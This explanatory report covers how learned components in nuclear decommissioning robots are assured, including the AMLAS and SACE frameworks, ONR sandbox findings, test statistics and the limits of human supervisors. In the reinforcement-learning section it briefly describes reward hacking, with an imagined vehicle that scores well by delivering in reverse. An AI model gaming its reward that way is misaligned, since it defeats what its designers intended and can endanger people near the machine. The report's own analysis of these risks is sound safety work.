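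Engineers normally assure software by writing a specification, writing code to meet it, and tracing every test back to a requirement. This is difficult when nobody can write the full specification. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a "semantic gap" between what people want a component to do and the requirements they write down. A worker who sorts waste knows that a spring is still a spring when it is bent, rusty or half-buried in sludge. For a learned component, examples in the data have to replace that knowledge. They do this fairly well for common situations, but accidents tend to happen in rare ones, which have few examples.

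As Adelard warned, retraining can also alter behaviour in unexpected places. A neural network uses the same internal numbers to identify different objects, so retraining it on a few hundred new pictures of springs can change how it identifies bolts.

The component's performance also depends on the data. UKAEA, Britain's fusion research body, has worked on software that detects sharp objects in gloveboxes. Its developers started with an existing program and pictures of common objects such as scissors and knives, then added pictures of sharp industrial objects. They took the training pictures inside gloveboxes under a range of lighting. This was sensible, but a good score on such pictures would still be little evidence of how the software would perform with a type of blade or lamp that wasn't in them.

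In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue that existing safety processes still work for autonomous systems but need additions, especially where learned components perceive and decide. Their university, York, has published two sets of additions, AMLAS for a single learned component and SACE for the whole autonomous system.

### AMLAS: six stages for a learned component

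At each stage of AMLAS, the developers produce evidence and a written argument for why it is good enough. Together, these arguments make up the safety case for the component. For an invented camera system that looks for springs, the stages might go like this:

1. Scoping. Engineers take the safety requirements for the whole robot and work out which ones the camera system has to meet. If a radiation detector checks the waste afterwards, the camera system has less to prove.
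2. Safety requirements. They turn these into things they can measure. One requirement might be to find at least 95% of the springs, and another to do so in any lighting the building has.
3. Data. They decide what data they need, collect it, and divide it into sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. Learning. They train the component, record their choices, and test it on the internal test data.
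5. Verification. They test the finished component on the data they set aside for this purpose.
6. Deployment. They install it in the robot, test the two together, and keep a log of wrong outputs.

A failure at any stage can send the developers back to an earlier one. For example, if the camera system misses springs in dim light, the developers may need more pictures, a different kind of network or a requirement for brighter lamps.

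The semantic gap causes most trouble in the second stage. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that must identify pedestrians in their correct position. A network that draws boxes on an image can't use that requirement directly, so developers translate it into a rule that no box may be more than 10% larger than the smallest box that would contain the person. Someone then has to argue that 10% is safe. Developers also have to treat some errors as worse than others. Reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than reading it as 30, although both count as one mistake in an accuracy score.

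In the third stage, the data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues mention a program for detecting acute kidney failure whose developers reported very good results, but 93.6% of the patients in its data were men. They also cite a program for examining images of the retina, which made 30% fewer errors when its developers replaced labels chosen by a majority vote of three specialists with labels the same specialists had agreed on together. In waste sorting, the equivalent of a specialist's label would be a laboratory measurement. These measurements are expensive, so developers will be tempted to rely on an experienced worker's judgment of what an object is.

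AMLAS doesn't define an acceptable level of risk. For a British nuclear site, that level has to come from the ALARP argument. Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for supervised learning, where people label the examples and training finishes before the component goes into use.

### SACE: eight stages for the whole system

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* covers everything around the component. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) set out eight stages in the latest version:

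1. Define where the robot will work, which decisions it will make for itself, and the situations it will meet.
2. Find the situations in which its decisions could cause harm.
3. Describe how it has to behave to keep those situations safe. This is the "safe operating concept".
4. Turn that description into safety requirements.
5. Show that the design meets the requirements at each level of detail.
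6. Look for failures in the design that could cause harm, and deal with them.
7. Make sure that the robot remains safe outside the conditions it was designed for.
8. Verify the system and its main parts.

In the second stage, engineers look at broken parts, how the robot interacts with its surroundings, and what it has to decide, because an autonomous robot can do harm even when nothing is broken. For example, it could mistake a sealed radiation source for a bolt and cut it in half while its motors, camera and saw all work properly.

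The seventh stage has no close equivalent in most safety cases for ordinary machines. The licensee has to show that the robot can recognise the edge of its operating envelope, leave and re-enter the envelope without causing harm, and keep the risk low while outside it. For a glovebox arm, that might mean putting down an object it can't identify and waiting. Recognising the edge may also need a learned component, in which case AMLAS applies to that component too.

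SACE covers only work done before the robot goes into use, and only one robot at a time. Hawkins and colleagues also assume that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe".

### The AI-assisted glovebox and the 2023 pilot

*Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics* (Burroughes, Marsland and colleagues, 2024) applies SACE to a robotic glovebox whose AI helps to prepare and process nuclear material. There aren't enough skilled operators for the growing stock of material, and a robot could work around the clock. In *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Hume (2024) of UKAEA calls the work a first-of-a-kind safety case for an autonomous glovebox. The safety case was for an initial design, so it could show how the argument fits together but had no operating record to support that argument.

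The safety case was supplied to ONR's sandbox, a forum for informal discussion with regulators. ONR/Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)* (2023) reports the findings of the first sandbox project, a pilot that examined a robotic glovebox for highly radioactive material and an unrelated use of AI in checking reactor components. The main hazards of the glovebox were a leak, which could create a large amount of radioactive waste, and harm to the operator. Participants also asked whether the robotic arm might be strong enough to change the shape of the nuclear material, or might bring in something that slows neutrons. Either could make an accidental chain reaction more likely.

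The group considered two ways of using the AI. In one, a person moved the arms and the AI pushed back through the controls to prevent a collision. In the other, the AI carried out the whole task while a person supervised from a distance. The group wanted a separate hazard analysis for each because the same fault has different effects. If the AI loses track of the glass, the operator loses a warning in the first case, while in the second the arm may hit the glass.

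Most of the requirements that came out of the discussion were for the equipment around the AI:

- The main engineering change for autonomous operation would be to replace the ordinary glovebox with a containment strong enough to withstand any force the arm could produce in a fault.
- Conventional software could confirm the arm's movements one at a time.
- After a fault, the system should put itself in a safe state and give the operator enough time to decide what to do.
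- Instruments could look for side effects that the designers didn't expect, such as more dust or waste than usual.

The hardest question was how reliable the AI is. The group didn't think anyone could yet quantify an AI component's reliability, and worried that trying to would encourage the wrong behaviour. Earlier attempts to give AI a "safety integrity level", the standard grade for the reliability of safety equipment, had failed. Hume makes a similar point about the international technical report on AI and functional safety, which supplies terms and things to consider but no rules for reaching a given level.

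ONR and the Environment Agency therefore suggest that, where a failure could be serious, the licensee should assume the AI will fail with a probability of 1. This assumption is easy to accept for a collision with a strong wall, but much harder to accept for a task that depends on the AI being right. It also gives the licensee no credit for using a better AI, at least in that part of the safety case.

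ONR has since become a little more optimistic. In *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), ONR accepts that researchers still haven't found suitable ways to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences. But it sees signs that a good overall design may be enough to show that some systems containing AI are adequately safe.

### An arm that learns by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a score called a reward, and gradually learns to choose the actions that lead to higher total scores, without being told which actions are correct. This suits tasks such as grasping, where the correct movement is hard to specify but it is easy to see whether the object ended up in the right place.

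*Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning* (Imrie and Stefanakos, 2025) describes a York project that applied it to a robot arm for contaminated gloveboxes. The team used an ordinary industrial arm with a two-finger gripper and a 3D camera on each side. They added a makeshift glass wall to interfere with the cameras' view and 3D-printed imitation fuel pellets. Because the software needs a very large number of attempts to learn, they also simulated the whole setup.

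The team examined how each of the arm's functions could fail and how serious each failure would be, and separately studied the hazards that could come from the software. The resulting safety requirements were to classify objects correctly and put them in the right place, handle them safely, finish the task reliably, and leave the glovebox and the arrangement of things inside it intact.

Several assumptions made the analysis manageable, including that the objects are already untangled and that no person or outside sensor will correct the arm's mistakes. The second assumption is cautious because it makes the arm's job harder. The first makes the job easier, so a licensee with a canister of tangled scrap would need another machine to untangle it and another safety case for that machine.

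The simulator needs assurance too. If the simulated pellets are slightly less slippery than real ones, the arm may learn a grip that drops real pellets. Imrie and Stefanakos say the evidence will have to include how accurately the simulator models physics and how closely its scene matches the real workspace. They planned a fuller application of AMLAS, and they report no success rate for the arm.

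### The vehicle that passed until it started in the wrong place

The same team has published figures for a simpler machine, a simulated wheeled vehicle. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning and tries it on this vehicle, which has to deliver goods before its energy runs out while avoiding an obstacle and limiting its time in eight unsafe zones. The zones could stand for patches of radiation. There is no fixed dataset to inspect, so the third stage produces plans for training, testing and verification. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers don't see it.

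| | Requirement | Developers' test: 1,000 random starts | Verifiers' test: 500 random starts | Verifiers' test: 250 starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips that reach the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | No more than 20 steps | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Trips that end in a collision | No more than 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed both tests with random starts. When the verifiers started it 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle, it missed the targets for reaching the goal and for time in unsafe zones. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise returning to the third stage to reconsider the plans. The example is a good argument for having a separate team look for weak spots, because an average over random starts can hide a bad result in an uncommon situation.

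The figures are less conclusive than the table suggests. Near the obstacle, 144 of the 250 trips reached the goal. That is 6 fewer than required, but the shortfall could easily be due to chance. The developers' pass was just as marginal, at 602 trips when they needed 600. The vehicle was also required to spend no more than 20 steps in an unsafe zone, but the team compared that limit with an average. If the vehicle spent no steps there on half the trips and 32 on the other half, the average would be 16, but half the trips would break the limit.

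The reward didn't match the requirement either. The vehicle lost 0.1 points for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. There was no extra penalty at step 21, so nothing in the reward marked 20 steps as a limit. Reinforcement learning is prone to this kind of mismatch, which can lead to "reward hacking", where software scores well in a way its designers didn't want. Imrie and colleagues imagine a vehicle that learns to make every delivery in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its load.

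The verifiers also built a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle from 5,000 further trials. Running a model checker on it gave results similar to those of the random tests. As printed, their formulas swap the codes for collision and arrival, so they would require the vehicle to crash on at least 60% of trips. This is probably a misprint, because the results make sense. It still shows a risk of the method, since a model checker checks whatever formula it is given, even a wrong one.

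### What a run of successes can prove

Suppose that a component fails on a fraction p of the objects it sees, and that each object is an independent trial. The chance that it handles n objects in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of n trials without a failure would be less than 5%. The pond robot's figure of 1.5 years without a mistake comes from the same rule, because 3 divided by 1.5 years is 2 mistakes a year.

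The rule is manageable for modest claims. The second sandbox project also covered AI that looks for defects in X-rays of welds, where the industry standard is to detect 90% of the important defects, with 95% confidence. A program could meet this by finding 29 out of 29. (The developers train and test it only on images with defects, so the tests can't show how often it would raise a false alarm about a good weld.)

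For lower failure rates, the numbers soon get large. In a waste-sorting robot, the dangerous failure is to call an intermediate-level item low-level, so only intermediate-level items count as trials. If they make up 2% of the waste, the licensee has to sort 50 items to get one trial:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | Waste items to sort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15,000 |
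| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 150,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,500,000 |

The trials in the last row would take more than six years at one item every 30 seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year. A single failure would raise the number of trials needed by more than half. The licensee could speed up the test by adding more intermediate-level items, but it would have to show that these were as varied as the ones in the real waste.

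Variety matters because the trials have to be independent. Photographing each of 30 springs a hundred times doesn't give 3,000 independent trials. If the component can recognise those 30 springs, it will probably recognise them every time, so the licensee learns little about how it will handle a new one. Simulation can easily supply millions of varied trials, but the bound then applies to the component's performance in the simulator.

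The trials also have to come from the conditions in which the robot will work. Suppose that a component never fails on clean springs but fails on one in ten corroded springs. In a building where all the springs are clean, it could complete 3,000 trials without a failure, and the licensee would correctly put its failure rate in that building below 0.1%. In a building where a fifth of the springs are corroded, its failure rate would be 2%, twenty times that limit.

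This is why ONR and the Environment Agency say that testing is likely to be essential but may not be enough to support a reliability claim on its own. Splitting the job between independent layers also reduces the testing needed. Two layers that each fail 1 time in 100 can together achieve a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and each needs only about 300 trials.

### The 2025–26 project on waste

ONR ran the second sandbox project from September 2025 to March 2026 with the Environment Agency, two other regulators and several nuclear companies. The project covered only fairly simple AI components. Each did one task, learned from labelled examples, and stopped learning before it went into use. For waste, the participants discussed one component for sludge and another for sorting.

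The sludge component would measure how falling drops of sludge change shape on video. From this, it would estimate how runny the sludge is and advise an operator how full to make a waste skip. Sellafield Ltd has estimated that this could save £100 million to £500 million. The developers hadn't yet collected the training data and would probably do so by dropping materials with known properties in a test rig.

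The preliminary target is to get at least two drops right in every set of three. That sounds low, but the middle one of three readings is always acceptable if at least two of them are. If the component is right about each drop with probability q, and its errors are independent, the chance of getting at least two right is

3q²(1 − q) + q³

This comes to about 90% when q is 0.8 and 97% when q is 0.9. But three drops of the same sludge, filmed by the same camera, will often produce the same error, and then taking three readings helps much less. The target also does not specify how many sets may fall short.

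The sorting component looks for specific items in the waste, a job that workers now do by eye. A gamma detector, which uses no AI, then checks the radioactivity of the items the AI identifies. ONR puts the component's current detection performance at about 80%. The manual process, which combines careful inspection with gamma checks, has produced no misconsignments. The aim is to work faster while still producing none.

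ONR doesn't explain what the 80% measures. If it were the share of all items that the component labels correctly, it would be a poor result, because a program that labelled everything low-level would score 98% on waste that is 2% intermediate-level. The more natural reading is that the component finds about 80% of the items it is meant to find. ONR also doesn't say how many items workers have sorted in the manual process. By the rule above, a clean record over 3,000 intermediate-level items would rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000, while a clean record over 30 would rule out only a rate above 1 in 10.

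### Where to put the gamma check

An 80% detection rate can be acceptable or far too low, depending on which items the gamma detector checks. In an invented batch of 10,000 items, 200 are intermediate-level waste. The AI flags 160 of these, misses 40, and mistakenly flags 300 low-level items. The example makes the generous assumption that the gamma detector is always right.

| | Gamma check on flagged items only | Gamma check on everything before it leaves as low-level waste |
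|---|---|---|
| Items measured | 460 | 10,000 |
| Intermediate-level items sent out as low-level | 40 | 0 |
| The same, if the AI flags nothing at all | 200 | 0 |

A check on flagged items can only correct false alarms. The 40 missed items never reach the detector, so a better detector wouldn't help. To match the manual record with this check, the AI would have to find practically every intermediate-level item. A check on everything leaving as low-level waste also catches the items the AI misses. The last row assumes that the AI fails, as the pilot advised, and only the check on everything still works in that case.

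A real detector also makes mistakes. If it misses 1 intermediate-level item in 100 and its reading can override the AI's, about 2 of the 200 will get through. The licensee could cut this to 0.4 by sending every flagged item to the intermediate-level store whatever the detector shows, but the 300 items flagged by mistake would then take up space there. Gamma detectors are also poor at finding waste that gives off mainly alpha radiation.

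Even if a detector measures all the waste, one use for the AI is to reduce the number of boxes that fail. The licensee could then measure full boxes instead of single items. With 100 items to a box and the intermediate-level items spread at random, about 87 of 100 unsorted boxes would contain at least one. After the AI and the detector had removed the 160 flagged items, about 33 of the remaining 98 boxes would. The licensee would make about 560 measurements, compared with 10,000 for measuring every item separately, and would have far fewer boxes to reopen. However, other waste in a full box can shield a radioactive item in the middle, so the box detector has to be more sensitive.

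ONR's description doesn't make clear which arrangement the companies intend. A detector that checks "AI-identified items" sounds like a check on flagged items only. But if the AI picks out the low-level items and everything else stays in the intermediate-level route, the description fits the safer arrangement, because an item the AI overlooked would take up expensive storage space but wouldn't go to a landfill. The same question is open for the system planned for Oldbury.

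The project found no fundamental reason why the proposed uses would be incompatible with British regulation. ONR adds that this isn't a formal regulatory position, that it had limited information, and that whether either use is acceptable will depend on the detailed design. This suggests that a licensee may submit a safety case for a sorting AI, but that nobody has yet shown one would succeed. The finding doesn't extend to systems that learn while they work, do many different tasks or generate their own plans. ONR says that narrow AI can be easier to validate, because a person can look at an X-ray and check whether the program was right.

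### Retraining and drift

The 2023 pilot recommended locking the AI's software and controlling any changes to it. A system that keeps learning might be acceptable as an aid with no safety role, but the group thought a licensee was unlikely to be able to justify one for safe operation. Continued learning also makes it hard to establish which version of the robot the regulator agreed to, and it could conflict with the site licence conditions on modifying plant and on operating instructions.

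Even when the software is locked, its performance can change gradually, which engineers call "drift", because conditions around it change. Motors age, lamps dim, and the waste at the bottom of a store may look different from the waste at the top. The pilot group warned that factory tests may not carry over to the site for this reason, so the licensee may have to repeat them there. The group also doubted that it would be easy to train the AI to detect failures in its own camera or lighting, and wanted conventional protection against them.

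The position of the gamma check also affects whether staff notice drift. Suppose radiation slowly darkens the camera's lens, and the AI goes from finding 80% of the intermediate-level items to finding 60%. If every item is checked, the detector catches 80 missed items in each batch instead of 40, and the problem is obvious. With a check on flagged items only, staff see 120 confirmed items instead of 160 and might well conclude that the waste has become less radioactive.

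For early operation, ONR suggests starting with strict controls, counting the AI's false alarms and misses, and removing any controls that prove unnecessary. Checking every item takes the most measurements, so it is an obvious candidate for removal once the AI has done well, but it is also how the licensee finds out about misses. As a compromise, the licensee could keep measuring a random sample of unflagged items. In the example, 40 of the 9,540 unflagged items are intermediate-level, so a sample of 1,000 should contain about 4 of them, or about 8 after the lens had darkened. An increase of that size in a single batch is enough to raise suspicion, but not to prove much.

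When the licensee does change something, ONR expects it to assess what the change could affect and revalidate in proportion, not to repeat every test. This is sensible for a new lamp of the same type but harder to apply to retraining, because someone would have to know in advance which behaviour the new data might alter. The licensee can at least run the new version on all the old tests and look for items that the previous version got right and the new one gets wrong. It also needs some fresh test items, because developers who use the same test many times gradually fit the component to it.

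Moving the AI to another building or another kind of waste is a larger change. ONR and the Environment Agency say the licensee should assume the existing training data is no longer adequate unless it can show otherwise. ONR thinks general lessons from one use could speed up the next, but still expects the licensee to revalidate the system. Revalidation could reduce the expected savings. The NDA's estimate of more than £400 million in savings from autonomous sorting depends on using it for many kinds of mixed waste across its sites, and each kind would need its own pictures, measurements and trials.

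## What a human supervisor can and cannot do

When a licensee can't show that a learned component is reliable enough on its own, an obvious remedy is to have a person watch over it. There are three common ways to do this. For some invented clean-up tasks, they might look like this:

- Human in command: the robot acts only when someone asks it to, and does only the task they specify. An operator tells a crawler to photograph one length of ventilation duct. It takes the photographs, then waits for another request.
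- Human in the loop: an arm in a glovebox shows where it would grip an object, and doesn't move until the operator agrees.
- Human on the loop: a robot scrubs a contaminated wall without waiting for approval, while an operator follows it on a screen with a stop button in reach.

The last two differ most when the supervisor does nothing. If neither operator responds, the glovebox arm stays still and the other robot keeps scrubbing. Human in command is a different kind of category because it describes who starts the task and how broad it is. Even if the crawler is allowed to choose its own route through the duct, someone still has to decide whether to watch it.

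### Where the three terms come from

Adelard's report for ONR credits this scheme to the "EU AI Safety Act", and its reference leads to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. Article 14 requires human oversight but doesn't mention the three forms. They appear together in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which an expert group wrote five years before the Act became law. The Act's preamble refers to those guidelines, as In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* points out. The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" are older still, and *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) cites a 2016 paper for them.

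The definitions have also changed. In the guidelines, a human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle, which *Human Agency and Oversight*, a page that reproduces the text, calls "neither possible nor desirable" in many cases. A human in command oversees the AI's activity as a whole and decides whether, when and how to use it, according to a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons. That could describe the manager of a whole site. Adelard's definition is much narrower, so a licensee that writes "human in command" in a safety case should explain which definition it means.

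### What regulators ask for

Adelard considers human in the loop the most realistic arrangement for AI in nuclear work. It would reserve human in command for more critical uses, or for introducing a new system before giving it more autonomy. It also warns that human in the loop may not suit fast decisions or large volumes of data. If a waste-sorting robot handled an item every 30 seconds, a supervisor approving each one would have to give 960 approvals in an eight-hour day. That is possible, but the supervisor probably couldn't give each item much thought. Adelard gave its advice as a consultant to ONR, which hasn't made it a requirement.

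The 2024 paper by CNSC, ONR and US NRC, which by its own disclaimer is neither a requirement nor guidance, explains why AI is harder to supervise than other equipment. Reactor operators can memorise the logic of a conventional control circuit, so they can usually tell when it goes wrong, but they can't do that with a neural network. They may second-guess everything it does, or they may come to assume that it is always right and stop checking, so that they are no longer an effective backup. The regulators want designers to work out how a person will learn that they need to step in, how control will pass to them, and when it can return to the AI.

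The European Commission's *Article 14*, part of the EU AI Act, will legally require that people who oversee a high-risk AI system can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, and halt it in a safe state. The supplier must also enable them to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect in July. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses of AI that the Act itself lists, such as policing and employment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

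Most robots will probably never come under Article 14 directly, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where the article doesn't apply. The Commission has to write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Until it does, nobody can say exactly what oversight a robot arm for a French decommissioning site will need. In Great Britain, where neither the Act nor the Regulation applies, a licensee that relies on a supervisor has to justify that reliance in its safety case, as it would for any other protection.

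Article 14 also sets no minimum success rate for supervisors. It requires that people be able to oversee the system, and showing that they can is easier than showing that they will catch its mistakes. The EU's data protection supervisor warns that adding a person to an automated decision doesn't ensure a better outcome (EDPS, 2025). The warning is about decisions that affect people's rights, but it applies to robots too.

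### The argument for a supervisor

The reasoning behind human supervision seems to be this:

1. When the robot makes a dangerous mistake, the supervisor notices.
2. The supervisor understands the mistake well enough to choose a response.
3. The supervisor responds before the harm occurs.
4. The response available to them prevents the harm.
5. So a supervised robot is safe even if its software isn't.

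The supervisor prevents an accident only if all four steps work. Suppose each step works nine times in ten when the steps before it have worked. The supervisor then prevents about 66% of the accidents (0.9⁴). In ONR's crane example, even the least reliable class of equipment had to work at least nine times in ten. To match that, a supervisor would need each step to work more than 97% of the time.

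A supervisor who stops two accidents in three is still well worth having, but a safety case that relies on the supervisor to stop nearly all of them needs evidence for each step. The best-known experiments come from other industries, mainly aviation, medicine and driving, so their figures show what can go wrong and roughly how badly, but they aren't estimates for a nuclear operator.

### Noticing the mistake

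*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of why people struggle to supervise automation. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching for rare events, and they will have had little practice at taking over.

Norman Mackworth measured how vigilance declines over time in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and had to report its occasional double steps. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. A robot is more interesting to watch than a blank dial, but that difference may fade within weeks.

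Supervisors can miss failures because they are busy as well as because they are bored. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave people a simple flight simulation. They had to steer and manage the fuel by hand while an automated system watched the engine gauges and corrected any faults, and step in when it missed one. People whose automation stayed at the same level of reliability, whether high or low, caught about 33% of its failures. Those whose automation alternated between high and low reliability caught about 82%. When people had only the engines to monitor, they caught nearly all the failures. This suggests that a licensee shouldn't give the supervisor other work, such as filling in the waste records or looking after a second robot, even though saving staff time is one of the reasons for buying the robot.

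Better software makes each remaining mistake harder to spot. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage X-rays, as they report in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005). When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of them. When one image in a hundred did, they missed 30%. If a supervisor of a sorting robot behaved in the same way, then out of 1,000 proposals:

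- With 500 wrong proposals, the supervisor would miss 35.
- With 10 wrong proposals, the supervisor would miss 3.

The better software is still much safer, but while its mistakes have fallen fifty-fold, those that get past the supervisor have fallen only about twelvefold. A licensee that measured its supervisors' performance on an early, error-prone version would therefore overestimate the share of mistakes they would catch in the final one.

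### Relying on the machine's suggestion

People in those experiments failed to see something, but people can also look at a mistake and agree with it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this on 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Each radiologist sorted 50 breast X-rays into standard categories, and each X-ray came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

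These radiologists were fully in the loop because they made every decision. Experience helped, but the experts still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Some of those cases may have been hard anyway, and the study had no group that worked without suggestions, so we can't attribute the whole gap to over-reliance.

In a 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received sound AI advice on six written cases, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. Doctors given sound advice scored about 85% for their diagnoses, and those given faulty advice about 73%. The trial didn't include untrained doctors, so it can't show whether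 the course reduced the effect, but the course didn't remove it. This matters for Article 14 of the AI Act, which relies partly on people staying aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for reducing this bias between the companies that supply AI and those that use it.

Operators can also trust a robot too little. Adelard points out that they may ignore a system that raises too many false alarms, or one that made a few obvious mistakes in its first week. The licensee wants them to trust the robot only where it performs well, which is hard when nobody has found all the situations where it performs badly.

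### Seeing through cameras

A supervisor in the next building, or off site like the operators of Sellafield's walking robot, knows only what the sensors show. *"Where Am I?" Acquiring Situation Awareness Using a Remote Robot Platform* (Yanco and Drury, 2004) found that people operating a search-and-rescue robot spent, on average, about 30% of their time solely on working out where the robot was and what was around it.

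Those people were driving the robot, so they had a reason to build a mental picture of its surroundings. Someone who supervises an autonomous robot can go for hours without such a picture and then suddenly need it. A single camera also gives little sense of depth. On a screen, a gripper 2 centimetres from a glovebox window can look much the same as one 10 centimetres away, and the arm may hide the gap. A second camera at right angles to the first would help a good deal, as would a display of the measured distance, provided the measurement doesn't come from the software the operator is supposed to be checking.

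### Understanding what is wrong

An operator who notices a robot doing something odd may not be able to tell whether it is a fault. If an arm that should be putting cans in a tray pushes one away, it may be making room for a larger can, or it may have lost track of the tray. Adelard warns that the first moves of a good plan can look just like a fault, particularly if the robot plans long sequences. Some real faults have no visible symptoms. If the software mistakes one grey metal object for another, the arm will move as smoothly to the wrong container as it would to the right one.

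Explanations from the robot would help, but Adelard doesn't think current AI can give a correct and understandable account of why it produced an output. A more modest explanation may be enough. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran five experiments in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. This suggests that a sorting robot should display the object's radiation reading beside the limit for the proposed container, which an operator can check at a glance. A paragraph about why the software classified the object as a bolt would be much less useful.

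The licensee can also rely less on the operator's understanding. Adelard distinguishes suspecting that something is wrong from finding the cause and correcting it. An operator needs only the suspicion to press a stop button. If managers treat false alarms as a normal part of the job, the operator can stop the arm first and work out what it was doing afterwards. This is good practice as long as stopping is safe and doesn't happen every few minutes.

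### Acting in time

Suppose that a robot arm moves at 0.25 metres per second. The video and the stop command together take 0.3 seconds to travel, and the operator takes 1.5 seconds to react. Before the arm begins to slow down, it travels

0.25 × (0.3 + 1.5) = 0.45 metres

If the arm then slows at 0.5 m/s², it needs another 6 centimetres to stop. In a glovebox a metre wide, it could easily hit the window before then.

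The 1.5 seconds assumes an operator who is watching with a hand near the button. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, give an idea of what happens otherwise. They put 26 drivers in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway and occasionally asked them to take over in non-emergency conditions. The median driver took about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 if they had been reading, and the slowest took more than 20. Taking the wheel involves more than pressing a button, so these times are probably too long for a simple stop, but they are more relevant to an operator who has to steer the arm out of trouble.

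| | Reaction time | Distance before the arm starts to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Alert operator, no delay in the link | 1.5 seconds | 0.38 metres |
| Alert operator, 0.3-second delay | 1.5 seconds | 0.45 metres |
| Median driver taking over, same delay | 4.6 seconds | 1.2 metres |
| Median driver who had been reading, same delay | 6.1 seconds | 1.6 metres |

A faster link would shorten the 0.45 metres by at most 7 or 8 centimetres, because the arm travels most of that distance while the person reacts. Slowing the arm to a tenth of its speed would cut the distance to 4.5 centimetres, but every movement would take ten times as long. With an automatic monitor that reacts in a tenth of a second, the arm would travel only 2.5 centimetres at full speed. Relying on a supervisor to prevent collisions therefore makes little sense. A person is much better suited to catching mistakes that develop slowly,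 such as a tray filling up with the wrong kind of waste. At Springfields, the operator could be a reasonable protection against the laser cutting into the wall, because the wall would take so long to cut through.

Delay does more damage once the operator has to steer. In *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems* (1993), MacKenzie and Ware had people move a pointer to targets on a computer screen. A lag of 225 milliseconds made their movements take 64% longer and more than tripled their errors. Sheridan and Ferrell, in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (1963), found that with delays of a second or more, operators of a simple remote arm made a short movement, waited to see the result, and then made another. This is slow but keeps the arm under control, though it doesn't help someone who has just taken over an arm that is already moving towards a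 window.

### Having an action that helps

A stop button helps only if the robot can stop safely. An arm that loses power may drop what it is holding, and a robot that halts in a doorway can block the route needed to retrieve it. The supervisor may need to hold the load still, lower it, or back the robot out the way it came in. The licensee has to provide controls for each of these actions and test them with the robot in awkward positions.

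A supervisor cannot undo some of a robot's mistakes. Once an arm has cut into a sealed radiation source, stopping it limits the damage but doesn't reseal the source. The supervisor has to stop the arm before it cuts, but someone who is only watching it move may not see that anything is wrong until the blade touches the metal.

### Loss of skill

When none of the automatic options works, the supervisor has to do the job by hand. Adelard says that operators need to be able to do the task themselves, partly so that they can judge the AI's output. Remote operation takes years to learn, and supervisors of a reliable robot get almost no practice. If six people take turns supervising the pond robot, which stops unexpectedly 12 times a year, each of them will recover it about twice a year. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because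 people so rarely have to step in.

Evidence that skills fade comes from aviation and, more recently, from medicine. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. After years of automated flying, the pilots had mostly kept their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. If robot operators are similar, they will need to practise working out what is in the cell and what to do next, as well as moving the arm.

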